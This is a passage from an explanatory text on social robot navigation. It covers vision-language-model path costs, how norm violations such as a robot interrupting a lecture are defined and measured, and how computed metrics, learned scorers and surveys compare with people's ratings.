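Instead of choosing a path outright, a model can add a social cost to the planner's own costs. Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao (2026), in *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation*, describe how VLM-Social-Nav does this. The model recommends a movement, and the planner combines a cost based on that recommendation with its costs for distance and obstacles. In simplified form, the planner looks for the lowest value of

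J = (length in metres) + w · (social cost)

Suppose a robot scores each path by adding its length in metres to w times its social penalty, then takes the path with the lowest total. Three paths lead past a photographer. The direct one is 12 metres long, passes in front of the camera and has a penalty of 9. A 14-metre path runs behind the person posing, but still in the picture, and has a penalty of 4. A 15-metre path behind the photographer has a penalty of 1. With w = 0.2, the totals are 13.8, 14.8 and 15.2, so the robot takes the direct path and spoils the picture. With w = 0.5, they are 16.5, 16.0 and 15.5, so it goes behind the photographer. Designers can see and adjust this trade-off, but somebody has to choose w. If a vision-language model picks the path itself, the trade-off is hidden inside the model.

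Delay is a problem for both methods. According to Cai and colleagues, models take between a few hundred milliseconds and several seconds to answer, while a robot among people usually has to update its movement about ten times a second or more. Suppose the delivery robot in the narrow corridor sees someone 8 metres away and waits 3 seconds for an answer. At a combined speed of 1.7 metres per second, they are then 2.9 metres apart, but the robot needs at least 3.2 metres to move aside in time. The controller therefore has to keep working with the model's last answer, and a fixed rule such as "keep left" is better in a corridor.

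A good explanation also doesn't guarantee a good choice. In *Probing Prompt Design for Socially Compliant Robot Navigation with Vision Language Models*, Xiao and Yamasaki (2026) trained small models on pictures paired with people's descriptions of the scene, reasoning and recommended actions. Training improved the models' text much more than their choice of action. One trained model's reasoning had a similarity of 0.71 to people's, where 1 means identical, but it chose the same action as people in only 27 of 60 test pictures. But the similarity score is a weak test of understanding, since "turn left to pass safely" and "turn right to pass safely" are nearly the same sentence.

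Changing the prompt also changed the actions. Without training, GPT-4o chose the recommended action in 33 of the 60 pictures, and in 38 when the prompt told it to explain its reasoning and compete against humans. A difference of five pictures is too small to recommend that wording, but Xiao and Yamasaki also found prompts that made trained models much worse. A team that rewrites its robot's prompt should therefore test what the robot does as well as what it writes.

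For the adapter errand, the main weakness of choosing between paths is that the model cannot choose to wait. If the planner offers four routes to the lectern and the prompt requires the model to pick one, it can only pick the route that interrupts the lecture least. The model in Fang and colleagues' system also receives only the current image, so it can miss the part of a queue outside the camera's view, and it would not retain a timetable.

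The same method could work one level up, in the task planner. The software would offer the model a few complete plans, such as entering now, waiting outside, messaging Dr Lind or delivering a parcel first. It would also tell the model that the lecture ends at 10:50 and that nobody has called the adapter urgent. A few seconds' delay would hardly matter, because the robot could choose a plan before leaving.

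## How a violation is defined and measured

Delivery counts don't show how often robots break unstated norms. Finding out takes a definition of a violation and a way to measure it.

For errands, a workable definition has four conditions. A robot violates an unstated norm if

1. the norm applied at that place and time,
2. the robot could have followed it,
3. the robot broke it at some point, however the errand ended, and
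4. no accepted exception covered the case.

A robot can fail an errand without violating a norm. If it waits outside hall 2 and Dr Lind leaves by another door, the errand fails but the robot has broken no norm. If it drives into hall 3 by mistake while somebody else is lecturing, it has both failed the errand and broken a norm.

The second condition rules out accidents. Suppose the robot's brakes fail on a ramp and it rolls into hall 2. The disturbance should still be recorded, because the students lose as much time as if the robot had driven in on purpose. But it isn't a violation, because no change to the robot's planning would have prevented it. If the robot instead drives in because nobody gave it the timetable, that is a violation caused by missing information, since the robot could still have waited.

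Exceptions are harder to define. In *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, Anthony Francis and colleagues give the example of a hospital robot bringing a doctor an emergency drug, where success matters more than politeness. In *A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, by contrast, Singamaneni, Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues (2023) expect a socially aware robot to resolve conflicts considerately even if its own task may suffer. Both positions are reasonable. Testers should therefore write down which errands justify which intrusions before a trial starts, because afterwards they could find an urgent reason for almost anything the robot did.

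*NormGym* defines violations by how others react. A newcomer joins a simulated community with a hidden, arbitrary rule, such as which door to leave by. The newcomer can break the rule, but a red cross then appears for everyone to see. This definition works in a simulator because the reaction is automatic. In a lecture hall, it would not count a robot's behavior as a violation if 200 students were annoyed but said nothing.

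### Two deliveries of one adapter

Suppose two robots each receive the adapter at 10:20, and nothing about the lecture is urgent. One drives down a wide side aisle of hall 2, staying at least 2 metres from everyone, leaves the adapter on the front desk at 10:24 and announces the delivery. The other waits outside and hands the adapter to Dr Lind at 10:50, but passes close to a student on its way to the door. Over five seconds, the gap between them is 1.0, 0.6, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 metres. Most people would probably say the robot that waited behaved better, though not perfectly.

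Many measures are based on distance. One of them adds up how far and for how long a robot intrudes on people's personal space:

I = Σₜ max(0, 1.2 − dₜ)·Δt

Here dₜ is the gap in metres to the nearest bystander at time step t, and Δt is the length of a step in seconds. The robot that enters the lecture scores 0, and the one that waits scores 0.2 + 0.6 + 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 2.8 metre-seconds.

The sum should leave out the person receiving an object. A robot has to enter someone's personal space to hand them something, as Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*. If Dr Lind stands 0.6 metres away for ten seconds, counting the handover would add 6 metre-seconds, more than twice as much as the brush with the student.

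Another common measure is the share of time a robot spends too close to somebody. The robot that waits is within 1.2 metres of the student for 5 of its 1,800 seconds, or about 0.3%. If the lecture had lasted an hour longer, the same 5 seconds would have been only about 0.1%, so a robot can improve this figure by standing idle for longer.

Instead of distances, testers can measure what the robot does to other people's time:

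L = Σᵢ (time person i needs with the robot there − time person i would have needed without it)

*NormGym* uses a similar measure, the average number of steps that the other members of the community take to reach their goals. This count captures detours in a corridor, but the students in hall 2 are sitting down and take no extra steps when a robot comes in. They lose 100 person-minutes of lecture time in all, while the student in the corridor loses perhaps 2 seconds.

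Lost work is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same lecture without the robot. An observer could time how long Dr Lind stops speaking, but not how long the students take to start following the proof again. Counting finished work can also miss the disturbance. In Banerjee and colleagues' mock factory, badly timed interruptions didn't reduce the number of tasks people completed.

Researchers can ask people about the disturbance directly in a questionnaire, but the result depends on the question. Francis and colleagues suggest asking "How safe was the robot's motion?", with four answers from "unsafe" to "safe" and a fifth for "not applicable". *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* (2026) includes the statement "The way the robot moved made me uncomfortable." A student in hall 2 could honestly answer "safe" to the first and disagree with the second, even though the robot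 intruded, because it moved slowly and kept its distance. To measure whether the robot broke the norm, researchers would need to include a statement such as "The robot came at an appropriate moment."

A scenario check tests for a particular violation. For hall 2, it could fail any run in which the robot is inside the hall while the lecture is on. Zhao and colleagues apply such checks to the whole sequence of actions, so a violation midway still counts if the robot goes on to reach its goal. This matters here because both deliveries end the same way, with the adapter in Dr Lind's possession. Their main score is

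joint success = (1/N) Σᵢ Gᵢ·Cᵢ

where N is the number of runs, Gᵢ is 1 if the robot reached the goal in run i, and Cᵢ is 1 if it followed the norm. The robot that enters scores 1 × 0 = 0 and the robot that waits scores 1 × 1 = 1.

However, a check detects only violations of the norm it was written for, so this one misses the brush with the student. Suppose the testers add a check that fails any robot that comes within 0.45 metres of a bystander. If joint success requires passing both checks, both robots score 0, although one disturbed 200 people and the other only one. Testers who measure several norms therefore need to report each check separately or grade violations by severity.

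Finally, researchers can train a program to predict how people would rate a run. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues built such a metric, called SN26, from 4,402 rated recordings, most of them simulated. A neural network processes a run step by step and outputs a score s′ between 0 and 1. Training reduces the average of (s′ − s)², where s is the score a person gave. The network's inputs are distances, speeds, collisions and ten numbers that a language model derives from a description of the errand, such as its urgency and how far the robot should keep from people.

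None of the ten numbers measures whether the robot should be in the room. When the team removed one group of inputs at a time, SN26 performed worst without the data on collisions and intrusions into people's space. SN26 would therefore probably give the robot that enters the higher score.

| Measure | Robot that enters | Robot that waits | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gap to a bystander | 2 m | 0.2 m | Enters |
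| Intrusion on personal space | 0 | 2.8 metre-seconds | Enters |
| Share of time within 1.2 m | 0% | 0.3% | Enters |
| Time until the adapter arrives | 4 min | 30 min | Enters |
| Delay to people walking | 0 | 2 s | Enters |
| Lecture time lost | 100 person-minutes | 0 | Waits |
| "The robot came at an appropriate moment" (invented averages, 1 to 5) | 1.8 | 4.3 | Waits |
| Check for staying out of the lecture | Fails | Passes | Waits |
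| SN26 | Probably higher | Probably lower | Enters |

Every measure of distance ranks the wrong robot first, and changing the threshold doesn't solve this. A limit of 3 metres would also penalize the robot in the hall, but the penalty would be the same if the robot had made the delivery five minutes before the lecture, with the students already seated. The measures that rank the robots correctly all include some information about the lecture, which somebody had to supply.

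### Recommendations for testers

Francis and colleagues based their recommendations on discussions at a 2022 research symposium. They want a robot to reach its goals without making things worse for the people around it, and they name eight principles. Seven are aims: safety, comfort, legibility (making its intentions clear), politeness, compliance with social norms, understanding others, and taking the initiative to resolve problems. The eighth, context, determines how much each of the others matters.

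Francis and colleagues recommend different measures at different stages of a robot's development. Testers should first use computed metrics in simulation to reject bad policies before the robot encounters people. Metrics trained on human ratings can help developers improve the robot. Once it is reliable, people should rate it in surveys whose questions researchers have tested. Many of the symposium's participants considered such ratings the gold standard, although others objected that surveys are expensive and hard to get right. Francis and colleagues also recommend reporting several kinds of measure together, with their thresholds, averages and the spread of results.

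The computed metrics that Francis and colleagues list include successes, collisions, path length, speed, jerkiness and distance to people. These describe movement well, but none of them shows whether a robot entered a room at the wrong time. The list also includes timeouts, time spent standing still, and failures to get closer to the goal for a set period, all of which count against a robot that waits. With a time limit of 20 minutes, the robot outside hall 2 would fail the errand at 10:40. Francis and colleagues do say that testers should set such limits to suit the context, and for errands this means allowing for the longest wait that good manners might require.

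They also warn that results can depend on who takes part in the tests. Several robots that had long avoided collisions around their developers later collided with visitors, probably because the developers had learned to keep out of the way without realising it. People who were new to robots also tolerated fewer errors than robotics researchers did. These are anecdotes from the symposium, but the same risk applies to an office robot first tested by the people who built it.

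### Do the numbers match people's ratings?

Surveys are expensive, so it would help to know which computed metrics can replace them. In *Metrics vs Surveys*, Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025) recorded a small wheeled robot among people in a laboratory, in eight situations with three runs each. Seventy people then watched animations of the 24 runs, seen from above, and rated how unobtrusive, friendly and smooth the robot was, and how early it moved to avoid people.

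The team compared these ratings with 11 metrics. The smallest distance to a person, the time spent very close to people and the time taken to reach the goal were among those that matched best. Path length did poorly, and no metric captured smoothness well. One of the more elaborate metrics also failed. It is called social work, and it applies the pushes of the social force model to the robot and everyone within 5 metres:

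SW = Wᵣ + Σᵢ Wₚ,ᵢ

Wᵣ adds up the forces on the robot from people and obstacles during the run, and Wₚ,ᵢ adds up the robot's forces on person i. Trepella and colleagues found this measure too noisy to be a reliable guide to social quality.

The team also tested whether the metrics would sort the 24 runs into the same two groups as the ratings did. They used a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance. All 11 metrics together scored −0.04, while the best set of five scored 0.54. But they had tried all 2,047 possible sets on the same 24 runs, so some would have done well by luck. The set of five needs testing on new runs before anyone relies on it.

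Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues also compared metrics with people's ratings. When they compared only the order of the runs, as Trepella and colleagues did, the smallest distance to a person had a correlation of 0.397 with the ratings. The two studies therefore roughly agree that distance is a moderately good guide to how people rate movement. The correlation was only 0.009 when measured by how well a straight line fits the data, probably because people care whether a robot passes at 0.2 or 0.8 metres but not whether it passes at 4 or 6.

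SN26 did much better than any single metric, with a linear correlation of 0.797 on runs it hadn't trained on, though it had the advantage of training on other ratings by the same group of people. Unlike a fixed distance, it also adapted to the errand. When the description said that a robot was fetching a fire extinguisher, SN26 gave the slowest runs scores close to zero and penalized passing near people less, so a trained metric can allow for some justified exceptions. But the description usually made little difference, and removing the inputs about urgency and speed raised the typical error only from 0.160 to 0.162.

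In both studies, people rated animations or videos of movement seen from above. Trepella and colleagues note that this method leaves out the psychological effect of sharing a space with a robot. It also can't show whether any metric would detect an interrupted lecture. Testing that would require raters who know that a lecture is on and recordings that include some robots that should have stayed outside.

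### Trust and comfort after a violation

A violation could also matter because people stop trusting the robot. *The Unspoken Rules of Engagement* (Lawrence, 2023) reviewed 69 studies of robots that follow or break social norms. The review was later published in a journal as *The Role of Social Norms in Human–Robot Interaction* (2025). People generally found robots that followed norms more acceptable and trustworthy, but in two studies, following norms didn't consistently make a robot seem more socially intelligent.

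Most research on violations concerned how robots talk, move and keep their distance. Only six studies looked at breaches of general good conduct, such as littering or jumping a queue, which are probably more like a robot driving into a lecture.

Lawrence added an experiment on such breaches. Sixty people each played a scavenger hunt against Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm, and believed they would earn $2 for every object they found. Fetch behaved well with half of them. With the other half, it rammed boxes marked "fragile", kept searching during the participant's turn, made a loud noise in a laboratory where people had to be quiet, and stole a cup from the participant's tray.

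| Questionnaire (possible range) | Fetch behaved well | Fetch broke norms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (5 to 25) | 14.7 | 12.6 |
| Discomfort (6 to 30) | 11.6 | 14.8 |
| Enjoyment (9 to 45) | 37.6 | 35.0 |
| Competence (5 to 25) | 18.9 | 17.9 |

The differences in trust, discomfort and enjoyment were statistically significant, though only narrowly for trust and enjoyment, and the difference in competence was not significant. Participants usually beat the well-behaved robot, while the robot that violated norms often won by a single object, so some of the lost trust and enjoyment may have come from losing the game and money. The rise in discomfort is the most convincing result, but the experiment can't show how much each of the four violations contributed to it.

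Participants also rated how much each violation had bothered them. The average was above the middle of the scale only for the overlong turn and the theft, the two that left participants themselves worse off. Damaging somebody else's boxes and disturbing other researchers bothered them less. If people on errands react similarly, a requester's ratings will understate the harm a robot does to bystanders, even if the requester is watching.

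Behaviour can be a misleading substitute for questionnaires. Participants showed more anger when Fetch broke norms, but also more amusement, so a program that treated smiles as approval would have misinterpreted some of them. In *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, 80 people played rock-paper-scissors with a robot that cheated, cursed, insulted them or behaved normally. All three violations caused strong emotional reactions, but only cheating made people talk to the robot more. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research, describes a study in which a robot's failures lowered people's reported trust but didn't change how they spoke. It adds that researchers still measure trust mainly by questionnaire.

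Trust is an indirect measure of manners. *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* measures trust with a questionnaire on whether people could rely on the robot to do what it was supposed to do. The staff member who sent the adapter might well trust the robot that drove straight to the front desk more than the one that took half an hour. Testers should therefore ask about reliability and unease separately, and ask bystanders as well as requesters.

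### Figures that mislead

Even when violations are measured well, a count of them means little without a count of the occasions on which the robot could have broken the norm. Suppose one robot drives into 3 lectures in a month and another drives into 12. If the first had only 5 deliveries to make during lectures and the second had 200, the first broke the norm in 60% of cases and the second in 6%. Every test in *NormGym* contains such an occasion, because a newcomer who takes the shortest path without regard to the norm always breaks it. The best language model tested there completed its task without a violation in 55.3% of tests, a figure that isn't inflated by tests in which no norm applied.

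A rate per occasion doesn't reflect how well a robot avoids situations where it could violate a norm. For example, a robot that schedules its deliveries between lectures rarely has an occasion to interrupt one. Reporting violations per 100 errands as well would show the benefit of this scheduling.

A robot that never leaves its charger follows every norm about lectures but completes no errands. Joint success excludes this case by counting only the runs in which the robot both achieves its goal and follows the norm. However, a low joint score doesn't show which of the two the robot failed at, so testers should also publish separate results for the goal and the norm.

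The opposite mistake is to count violations only in the errands that succeeded. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) calculates its social metrics this way, on the grounds that collisions and timeouts are reported separately and would otherwise dominate the social metrics. For errands, this could hide many violations. Suppose a robot completes 50 of 100 errands and intrudes on somebody in 5 of those, and in 30 of the 50 it doesn't complete, for instance by standing in a doorway until its time runs out. The published rate would be 10%, but the rate across all errands would be 35%.

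Averages can hide a single serious intrusion. For example, two robots could each average 0.28 metre-seconds of intrusion over 100 errands. One might pass somebody at 0.92 metres for a second on every errand, which nobody would mind. The other might keep its distance on 99 errands but stand 0.2 metres from a person for 28 seconds on the last. A histogram, which Francis and colleagues recommend, would show the difference, as would reporting the worst case.

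The last problem is treating one answer as correct when people disagree. To make their data more reliable, Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues dropped eight raters who contradicted themselves on repeated questions. They also dropped six whose answers were too far from the group's average, and kept 22 of the original 49. Removing careless answers makes sense, but someone who disagrees with the average may have been paying close attention. SN26 therefore predicts the views of a group partly selected for agreement, which may make it seem more accurate than it is.

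Instead of taking a majority vote, testers could report the percentage of people who accept what the robot did. Suppose a robot slips into hall 2 and silently gives the adapter to an assistant in the back row, and 55 of 100 students find this acceptable. A majority vote would label the behaviour correct and give the robot full marks, although 45 students object. A score of 55% keeps the objections visible, so the people who run the building can decide how much disagreement to tolerate for a faster delivery.
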